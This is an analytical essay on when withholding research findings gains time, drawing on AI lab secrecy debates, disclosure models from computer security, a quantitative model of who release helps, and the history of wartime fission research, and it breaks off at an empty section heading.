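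The GPT-4 report gives two reasons for withholding details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Gaining time for the first reason protects a company's sales, while gaining it for the second is meant to protect the public. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily about competition. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when more capable models could easily do serious harm. The case for secrecy about GPT-4 was therefore closer to the case for an ordinary trade secret. The Verge reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that, according to critics, withholding the details also made it harder to develop safeguards against the threats such models posed.

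Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger case for secrecy in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American companies were failing to protect their "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought having these secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He based this estimate on a trend of better algorithms cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a two-year lead is equivalent to having about 10 times as much computing power, and a four-year lead to about 100 times as much.

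He wanted the time for safety as well as military advantage. He argued that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could take an extra six months to make sure a highly capable system was safe, but with a lead of one or two months, it would have to race. He also cited Enrico Fermi's withheld wartime measurement of graphite as a case in which secrecy had kept a rival on the wrong path.

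Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected because only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, although thousands across the industry had access to such secrets. By Quist's formula, cutting the number of people who know a secret from 2,000 to 40 would make a deliberate leak 50 times less likely. But Quist's figure of one spy per 100,000 people is surely too low here. Aschenbrenner also worried that a Chinese company could offer an employee $100 million to change jobs, which might give the company the secrets without any spying.

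He anticipated the objection that tight security would slow American companies down, and replied that working at 90 per cent of full speed was better than having every result stolen. At that speed, a company would lose about five weeks a year, which is worthwhile if it protects a lead of a year or more. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues, however, that AI companies are a long way from security that could keep out a determined state, and that achieving it would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities work. If so, the companies would lose part of the time that secrecy was supposed to give them for safety.

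A more basic problem is that Aschenbrenner's proposals address only theft, one of the four ways a lead can end. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. He also expected American companies to be years ahead by default, which assumes that rivals would not soon make the same breakthroughs themselves. If rivals can make them within a few months, even perfect security would preserve the lead for only that long.

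*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that a rival would need 12 months to catch up, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper treats this as the longest a leading developer can delay without losing its lead. In its scenario, AI progresses in 18 months from automating programming to surpassing top human experts, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months because the risk rises steeply with capability. These figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a developer would gain the most safety by saving its lead for those final months, and would gain little if it had already used up the lead to release products sooner.

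## The view that withholding delays the wrong people

Withholding a finding keeps it from everyone outside, but some outsiders can get it another way much sooner than others. A state laboratory might reconstruct it in months, while a university researcher or a volunteer who maintains software might never manage to. People who argue that withholding gains time usually consider only a single rival, not this range of outsiders. Withholding mainly delays people who can't get the finding another way, and critics of secrecy argue that too many of them are people who would defend systems or check the finding.

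Locksmiths debated this in the nineteenth century. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, Tomlinson (1853) answered the fear that openly discussing weak locks would teach dishonesty. He wrote that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them", so silence would only stop honest people from learning that their locks were unsafe. He compared this to a recent alarm about adulterated milk in London, which told customers about a practice milkmen had always known.

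Tomlinson offered no evidence about what thieves knew, and he wrote about rogues as if they were all equally skilled. A book on locks might be very useful to a beginner even if a professional burglar would learn nothing from it. His argument also assumes that the owner of a bad lock can do something about it, such as buying a better one.

### When disclosure helps the defence

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) sets out to explain why computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. He uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees that happen will walk around it and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and badly for widely sold software, which attackers can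 easily probe many times, sharing what they learn.

A defender can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere, much as the user of a cipher can change its key. Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a hidden camera can watch many intruders without any of them learning where it is.

In 2004 Swire developed this into a model with two variables: how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model.

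| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Under the model, publication is better for security in the open source case, and secrecy is better in the military case. Disclosure has little effect on security in the public domain case, and it substantially helps both attackers and defenders in the information sharing case.

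Publication adds little to an army's defence, because the army knows who its defenders are, can tell them things privately and can order them to act. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many independent users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install a fix. In that situation, someone who shares a finding only with known defenders will miss many others.

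Swire also thinks open source advocates underestimate how often secrecy is useful, because they assume that attackers learn little from disclosure. Anyone using the model has to judge whether that assumption is true. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) reviews a draft. In it, the security specialist Adam Shostack noted that the model ranks effects only as high or low. He thought it was harder than Swire allowed to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and Swire agreed that this is often difficult. On whether attackers already know about a flaw, Shostack wrote that it is hard to tell how well the underground market in such information works.

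### What decides who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that determine the size of the effects in Swire's table. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied equally well to AI.

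Two of their factors apply to attackers and defenders alike:

- whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing about it from others
- whether they can understand it and put it to use

Three more apply only to defenders:

- how many more people would work on a solution
- whether an effective solution exists
- how easily the solution can spread

These factors explain why publishing a software flaw often helps defenders. Attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, programmers can often fix it within weeks, and an automatic update can deliver the repair. But when a researcher published a weakness in 2003 in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Tomlinson's argument is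 therefore weaker for some locks than for most software.

Shevlane and Dafoe infer that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Who is in the zone depends on what the holder publishes. If only a few scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes almost every other expert. If the publication contains a finished tool for attacking computers, the zone includes people with hardly any skill. Withholding delays whoever is in the zone, so the same policy might mainly hinder criminals in one case and defenders in another.

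They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same research. They argue that researchers should ask which decision they would want their whole field to make, because otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. That is good advice for a profession that can agree on rules, but less helpful to a company whose competitors will publish anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This partly contradicts the view that withholding delays the wrong people. They reason that AI can exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to change than code. The defenders may also be large technology companies whose researchers could make the discovery themselves.

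However, they weighed only the harm from misuse against the protection from it, leaving out the other benefits of openness. They mention separately that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing and hold them accountable. Their comparison therefore gives little weight to an outside researcher who wants to check a developer's safety claims, though secrecy may delay that researcher most.

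### A model of who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses mathematics to examine whether people would get withheld knowledge anyway. His paper is about whether a laboratory should release an AI model, so applying it to findings extends his argument. He compares sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, with defenders spread across many organisations. If the laboratory withholds its model, both groups look for a substitute. The adversaries may be able to steal the weights, build a similar model or use a foreign one, while defenders with little money may have fewer options.

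Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining a substitute, which he calls its rate, λ. His baseline values are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. He chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

With a constant rate, the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the laboratory releases the model immediately, every group has it, so release makes a difference only to those who would still have been waiting. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, the expected capability that release adds at time t is:

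q × e^(−λt)

If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, release adds 0.39q for adversaries and 0.50q for defenders after one year. Defenders gain more because, without it, they would have been more likely to still be waiting.

That calculation looks at a single date. To count all future access, Commey applies a discount rate, ρ, which makes later access worth less than earlier access. A group that gets a substitute at time T then has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives:

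λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year. Access is then worth 2.09 discounted years to adversaries and 1.90 to defenders, compared with 2.86 for a group that has the model from the start. Withholding takes away 0.77 discounted years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. The value of access always rises with λ, so under restriction the group that finds substitutes faster has more access.

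The comparison at one year depends heavily on the inputs, as the following cases show. The last two are Commey's own counterexamples.

| Case | Rates a year (adversaries, defenders) | Usefulness (adversaries, defenders) | Release adds for adversaries | Release adds for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 0.95, 0.70 | 1, 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Baseline rates and usefulness | 0.95, 0.70 | 1.10, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
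| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.20, 1.50 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model far more useful for attack | 2.00, 0.50 | 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, which cuts the gap at one year by more than half. With those values, release adds more for adversaries during roughly the first seven months and more for defenders after that. Someone worried about an attack next month could therefore use the same numbers as someone planning for next year and reach the opposite conclusion.

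### Applying the model to findings

Outsiders can differ widely in how long they take to reconstruct a withheld finding. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert at a rival laboratory needs a month on average, while an independent checker with little equipment needs two years. If their rates are constant, they are 12 and 0.5 a year. After three months of withholding, the rival will probably have the finding and the checker probably won't. Disclosure at that point adds e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, of the finding's usefulness for the rival, and e^(−0.125), or about 88 per cent, for the checker.

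After one week, the figures are 79 per cent for the expert and 99 per cent for the checker. Withholding delays both at first, so it can make sense if the holder needs only a week, for example to repair a flaw. It becomes much harder to justify on these grounds once the expert has had time to catch up.

The constant rate describes research poorly, because it makes the expert as likely to succeed on the first day as on the thirtieth. If the work always took exactly one month, disclosure would add 100 per cent for the expert at two weeks, instead of 63 per cent, and nothing at three months. A more realistic model would probably fall between the two, and the value of withholding would fall slowly at first and then rapidly.

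Commey also assumes that the groups' waiting times are independent. This assumption affects his estimates of harm but not the two formulas, which treat each group separately. His analysis leaves out events that give adversaries and defenders access on the same day, such as a foreign company publishing a comparable model. His analysis also treats access as all or nothing, although an outsider may reconstruct half of a finding or estimate a number only roughly.

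### Opportunists have no other route either

Opportunists, like defenders and checkers, would have to wait a long time. An opportunist who cannot reconstruct a finding has a rate close to zero, so disclosure adds almost the whole of q, whatever the date. If withholding delays people who have no other route to a finding, it delays opportunists most, and they are among the people it is meant to delay.

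In Commey's baseline with equal usefulness, release adds 0.50 units of capability for defenders at one year, 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and nearly 1 for opportunists. If the three groups count equally, release does more good than harm only if each unit does more than about 2.8 times as much good when defenders have it as it does harm when the other groups have it.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) apply similar reasoning to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argue that scientists can widely share dangerous findings that are easy to discover if the only likely wrongdoers are a few highly sophisticated groups, because those groups probably have the findings already or soon will. But publishing even an easy finding can be risky when there are many unsophisticated wrongdoers, since many of them could not have discovered it themselves. An expert's view that a finding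 is obvious is therefore weak evidence that publishing it is safe.

Software provides some evidence of this effect. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws disclosed fully to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. Tomlinson was therefore wrong if he meant that the dishonest learn nothing from publication. But the study doesn't settle whether full disclosure does more harm than good, which also depends on how much sooner people repair the flaws as a result.

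Commey includes opportunists when he compares four policies. He ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions and recorded which policy produced the best overall result in each.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and controls who uses the model | 18.3% |
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes the weights | 31.3% |
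| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

Each policy is best under some combinations of assumptions. The percentage of combinations in which a policy is best depends on the range of assumptions Commey chose to test, so it is not the probability that the policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them.

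In this model, at least, the argument depends more on how much harm opportunists would do than on how quickly capable adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of combinations of assumptions in the quarter of the range where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9 per cent where they found them fastest. It was best in 2.5 per cent where opportunistic misuse was least serious, and in 38.2 per cent where it was most serious.

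A head start helps defenders only if they use it before adversaries find a substitute. With Commey's baseline rates, defenders who get the model a year before the public have about a 70 per cent chance of doing so. In another of his examples, with slower defenders and much faster adversaries, the chance is only 11 per cent, and a longer head start barely improves it.

Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long either group takes to find a substitute and how much harm opportunists would do. Commey suggests that before a laboratory claims that restriction gives defenders time, it should name the people affected, list their other routes and estimate how much release would add for each group. He also points out that restriction protects a company's revenue whether or not it gives defenders any time, so the company may prefer more of it than is good for the public. A company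 can also be too keen on release, such as when publishing a model undercuts a competitor and other people bear the harm from misuse.

The harm opportunists can do with a finding depends on what the holder discloses. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task. If the developer has not released the model, an opportunist can do very little with the test score, while a checker can compare it with the company's safety claims. If the model is on sale, opportunists might learn from the same score which model to try, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. To verify the score, a checker will also need to see the questions and the model's answers, which are the parts of the finding an opportunist could use most easily.

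## Fission research, 1939–1945: what withholding hid and what silence revealed

Estimates of what secrecy gains are mostly guesses, because we rarely find out what a rival would have done with the withheld finding. Fission research during the Second World War provides better evidence, because physicists in several countries studied the same facts at the same time, some published while others kept quiet, and historians can now compare their private reports. The period bears on two disputed questions: whether hiding a measurable fact can mislead a capable rival, and whether the rival can learn something from the hiding itself.

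### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to a colleague at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Weart recounts that leading British physicists disliked the idea of secrecy and thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

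In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. If each split released two or more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and a chain reaction might be possible after all. Szilard, by now in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February 1939 that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

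Two teams at Columbia, one of them Szilard's, had just found the same thing and asked their journal to hold their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

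Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the agreement. They also doubted that anyone could keep private copies from Germany. In their cable, they called the proposal reasonable but too late, because an American press release in February had already reported neutrons from uranium. But those were the neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction.

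Columbia then decided to publish too. Szilard recalled that its senior physicist, George Pegram, had been influenced by news that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. That physicist knew only because Szilard had told him, and he had promised to keep quiet. So both decisions to publish rested partly on the mistaken belief that the secret was out.

On 22 April 1939 Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits it with prompting George Thomson's warning to the British government and two separate letters to German ministries. It may also have encouraged Soviet research.

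The German response had probably begun earlier. In *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, Popp and de Klerk (2023) report that once the March paper appeared, the head of the German army's weapons research department told his staff to collect everything published on fission. They date the first official meeting of experts to 24 April, two days after the April paper. If that date is right, the April paper can hardly have been the only cause.

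Other physicists could have discovered cheaply that fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and once the equipment was ready, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Counting them was harder, though three groups managed it that spring. Weart finds that only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, although Joliot and Fermi both assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on it. German physicists might therefore have needed months to think of the experiment and do it themselves. A delay of about five months would have lasted until the war began, when scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing such work.

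### The graphite measurement

A chain reaction in ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. The main candidates were heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made by the ton. Whether graphite would work depended on how strongly carbon absorbs slow neutrons. Physicists express this as an area, the absorption cross-section, which for carbon is a few millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).

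Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section at Columbia in the spring of 1940, using about four tons of graphite. They got 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite look promising as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, but he agreed not to publish it after Pegram asked him.

The physicist Werner Heisenberg had already given the German army the same number, 3.0 millibarns, in a report of December 1939 (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024, *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*). But this was a theoretical estimate, and two months later he doubted whether pure carbon would work. A colleague calculated that a reactor made of layers of uranium and carbon would fail if the figure reached 7.8. The Germans therefore had Fermi's number but no measurement to confirm it.

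Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tried to supply one in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere of graphite 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source at its centre and lowered it into water. They then compared the neutrons at different depths with and without a layer of cadmium, which blocks slow neutrons, around the graphite. This gave them the diffusion length, ℓ, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. The absorption cross-section is then:

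σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛℓ²)

N is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons without absorbing them. On Heisenberg's estimate, ℓ should have been 61 centimetres, but Bothe and Jensen found 36. Because ℓ is squared, the graphite's absorption cross-section came out about three times as large as expected, at 9.2 millibarns.

The extra absorption could have come from impurities, and boron was the most dangerous of them. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as strongly as a carbon atom, so five boron atoms per million carbon atoms are enough to double the absorption. The physicist Georg Joos had warned the army about boron in March 1940. To check, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. If the ash had contained all the impurities needed to explain the result, it would have absorbed about 25 per cent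 of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7 per cent. They concluded that carbon itself had an absorption cross-section of about 7.5 millibarns and was hardly usable as a moderator with ordinary uranium.

Some of the boron had escaped as gas when they burned the graphite. They had assumed that impurities which survived the very hot furnace where the graphite was made would also survive burning at a lower temperature. Fermi met the same problem that month, when the ash of an American graphite absorbed less than half as many neutrons as its measured boron content implied. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped during burning, but a physicist at the National Carbon Company told him that any such loss would be small.

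In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle reached Szilard's explanation by April 1941. He reported that the Siemens graphite Bothe had used contained enough boron that it might account for the difference, and by March 1942 he had narrowed the amount to six to eight atoms per million. Park and colleagues think Bothe never learned of this directly. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, so Germany's own secrecy may have helped preserve the error. With Hanle's figure and a better value for scattering, Bothe could have calculated about 5.0 millibarns, close to the 4.9 the Americans later used.

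### Whether the missing figure mattered

In February 1942, a German army review rejected graphite, and the project concentrated on heavy water. Most of the heavy water came from a plant in Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly attacked. *An Early History of Heavy Water* quotes a German official who called destroying the plant the "Norwegian National Sport". The Germans never got enough heavy water for a working reactor.

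Weart argues that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war by showing the Germans that carbon would work. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, likewise thinks the German effort might have been significantly different. *Piles of piles* (2020) says Bothe's result had profound consequences because it made the German programme depend on Norway for heavy water. Aschenbrenner read the episode the same way.

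Park and colleagues dispute this account. The army's reviewers acknowledged that the graphite contained some boron and that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure. They rejected graphite anyway because they thought it practically impossible to make anything purer. On this reading, the lack of suitable graphite held the Germans back more than the incorrect absorption figure did.

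Park and colleagues also recalculated the wartime measurements. Both sides had underestimated how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about a fifth too high.

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX graphite, United States, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, United States, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
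| AGOT graphite, United States, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, modern calculation | – | 3.2 |

Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 was thus close to the truth, but probably by luck. He had used impure commercial graphite, which should have given a higher result, and Park and colleagues think errors in his method lowered it. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

The Americans also needed more than two years to turn the promising number into a reactor. Early in 1942, physicists visited a company in Pennsylvania that made graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke, and a test that May came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. The government then gave graphite its highest production priority, and National Carbon raised its furnace temperatures and changed the soap it used to wash workers' clothes. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942. German manufacturers had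 lost their supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and steelmakers needed what remained.

Some evidence suggests that Germany could have obtained purer graphite. In 1947 a former director of the Siemens graphite works wrote to Heisenberg that his company could have supplied it at any time if anyone had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably true and blamed the authorities' lack of interest. But Park and colleagues suspect that the director was thinking of heating graphite to higher temperatures, which removes many impurities but not boron.

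If Fermi had published in the summer of 1940, Bothe would have had good reason to distrust his own result six months later and to look harder for boron. Hanle did that anyway by April 1941, so the Germans would have understood the problem only a few months sooner. Publication would probably have helped them most by giving them more confidence that pure carbon was worth the trouble, which might have led someone to ask Siemens for a better product.

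I doubt that publishing the withheld findings would have given Germany a bomb. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German uranium project had fewer than 100 staff and cost about $2 million in total, roughly a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project spent. They also argue that the scientists deliberately avoided making progress. That is harder to establish than the budget, but the budget alone would have ruled out anything like the American effort.

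In 1942 Kurt Diebner, who managed much of the project, published a compilation of neutron data in a German physics journal. It listed carbon's absorption as 3 millibarns, the number the Americans were hiding, and attributed the figure to Bothe. The figure was Heisenberg's old estimate, and Bothe later published a correction. The army had already made its decision, and the printed number did not revive work on graphite.

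Fermi's silence removed a chance to correct Bothe's error, though it did not cause the error. The British also thought carbon an unlikely choice, following French physicists who had escaped to England and favoured heavy water. Weart points out that the American figure could have changed their approach too. Keeping the figure out of physics journals may therefore have misdirected the British for as long as it misdirected the Germans.

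### A published step towards plutonium

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Uranium-238 is much harder to split than the rare uranium-235, but Turner predicted that neutrons in a reactor would turn some of it into a new element that would split easily. This element was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

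Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first new element in the sequence Turner had described. Weart says they hadn't seen the connection between their work and fission when they published the letter. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

The letter helped to settle the argument about secrecy in America. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications and was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless papers and sent the rest to a few researchers. It promised authors that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks Breit and his colleagues controlled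 all American publication on fission, without government involvement. In April an admiral had told the physicists that they could impose whatever censorship they liked, but that the government would do nothing.

Turner had reached his conclusion by reasoning, so another good physicist could have done the same without a laboratory. The Berkeley experiment required much more equipment, but anyone with access to a library could now read the result. A German physicist who combined that result with existing theories of fission had a route to plutonium. Yet Popp and de Klerk report that the German project did no work on plutonium.

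Fermi withheld his graphite measurement in 1940 and the Germans went wrong with graphite, but they also apparently didn't use the Berkeley result that McMillan and Abelson published that year. A rival can neglect a finding whether or not it is in print, so the German failure with graphite is not by itself evidence that secrecy caused it. Withholding Turner's paper may still have been sensible, because the paper explained why the Berkeley result mattered.

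### What Flerov learned from missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed what Breit's committee had done. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant, he got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's article marking his birth, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that papers on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that Soviet research resume.

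The silence also extended to Flerov's own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the head of the Soviet bomb project, as later saying that the complete lack of an American response to the discovery helped convince the Soviets a bomb was under way. The account is third-hand, from a bookseller's summary of an American physicist's book, but it fits Flerov's story. An important result normally attracts replies and attempts to repeat it, so its discoverer is well placed to notice when there are none.

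Flerov used only the journals and his sense of how much the field normally published to infer that a project probably existed. He did not learn how to build a bomb or how far the Americans had got. Breit's censorship was revealing because it began abruptly in a busy field. If American physicists had never published on fission, Flerov would have had no gap to notice.

Flerov's letter may not have been decisive. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), the physicist Viktor Maslov had already urged the commissar to start a military programme, despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. Flerov had a better argument to put to a government at war, because he could say not only that a bomb was possible, as Maslov had, but that the Americans seemed to believe it too. But according to Scientific Russia, the authorities recalled Flerov from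 the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. We can't tell how much effect the missing papers would have had without the spies.

Inferences from silence can also be right for the wrong reasons. In January 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram that said Joliot's experiments were secret, and assumed that Joliot was looking for neutrons from fission. Weart shows that the telegram was addressed to a visitor who had left Paris before Joliot began fission experiments, so it may have referred to other work. Joliot did soon start looking for the neutrons, and Szilard's mistaken reading led him to write to the right person.

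Censoring journals can't remove the other traces a project leaves. The Allies knew that Germany was accumulating heavy water, and according to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for it was a uranium chain reaction. German physicists either missed the gap in American journals or drew a weaker conclusion from it than Flerov did, judging by how those in British custody reacted to the news of Hiroshima.

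### Hiroshima

The Allies had interned Heisenberg and other leading German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. An American scientist quoted in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* described their first reaction to the bombing of 6 August 1945 as "utter incredulity". In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), the physicist Hans Bethe concludes from the recordings that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a bomb's critical mass. The Germans had known since 1939 that almost pure uranium-235 might make an enormous explosion, but they hadn't believed that anyone could produce enough of it during the war.

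Before Hiroshima, a government could find out whether an atomic bomb would work only by building the factories and trying to make one. According to Popp and de Klerk, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima accounted for about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost. After 6 August, anyone who read a newspaper knew that such a bomb worked. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014) describes how reports soon gave the approximate cost as well. Other governments could then weigh the expense of a bomb without having to gamble on untested physics.

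In a September 1944 letter quoted in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, Vannevar Bush and his wartime colleague James Conant advised the Secretary of War that the government would have to publish the essential scientific facts once it had used the weapon. The Smyth rules later specified which facts to publish, but no rule could conceal the explosion itself. Wellerstein recounts that former project scientists were soon arguing that there was "no secret to be kept". They exaggerated, because the government still held measurements and methods that a rival would have to work out or steal.

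Some governments learned more from the news than others. The Soviet Union already had a bomb project and good intelligence about the American one, so Hiroshima mainly confirmed what its physicists had been told and showed its leaders that the expense was justified. A country that had not yet started a project learned much more. It could skip the question that had divided Szilard and Fermi in 1939 and begin by obtaining uranium, building factories and training people to run them.

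## How long withheld findings lasted: bombs, ciphers and software flaws

In September 1944, the American officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up with the United States on the atomic bomb in three or four years. After the war, General Groves thought the Soviet Union might take as long as 20, partly because he believed it had little uranium. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

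Bush and Conant came closest, but they could not have known that Klaus Fuchs would give the Soviet Union a description of the bomb. The historian David Holloway judged that Soviet physicists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American design. If so, spying saved them two or three of the six or seven years they would otherwise have needed. Nobody can test that estimate, and it doesn't show how long complete secrecy would have lasted, because even without spies Soviet physicists would have had the Smyth Report and the news from Hiroshima.

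### Rebuilding a bomb on paper

The nine Pennsylvania physicists worked out the idea of implosion within months. According to Wellerstein, they were five faculty members and four graduate students, the youngest aged 22, who had worked on radar during the war. They began holding seminars in autumn 1945 and had compiled a manuscript by early 1946. Each deliberately presented a topic outside his or her expertise, to show that they didn't need to be experts. They read the Smyth Report and the prewar papers on fission, and extrapolated where the report was vague.

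When an official accused them of having seen secret reports, they explained that their figure for plutonium production came from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr in the *New York Times*, and that the word "implosion" was in the dictionary.

The Pennsylvania group had reconstructed a simplified form of an idea that the Manhattan Project had needed a large wartime research effort to make work. The group attempted no such effort. Their manuscript is good evidence that able outsiders can quickly guess a general approach once they know that some approach has succeeded, but it gives little evidence of how long the measurements and methods behind that approach would have stayed secret.

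The manuscript was also the first private work the Manhattan Project's declassification office had considered. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, pointed out that officials could ask the authors to omit assembly methods altogether, but any more specific request would reveal something. He advised the War Department to make no comment. Groves insisted on the cut, and the authors agreed. But they had already sent out 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript and the seminar notes, and their publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients.

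The book appeared in late 1948, without the section on bomb design, and attracted almost no attention. The government kept implosion classified until 1951, when it released the idea for use as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. By then the Soviet Union had shown that it had mastered the technique.

### The Nth Country Experiment

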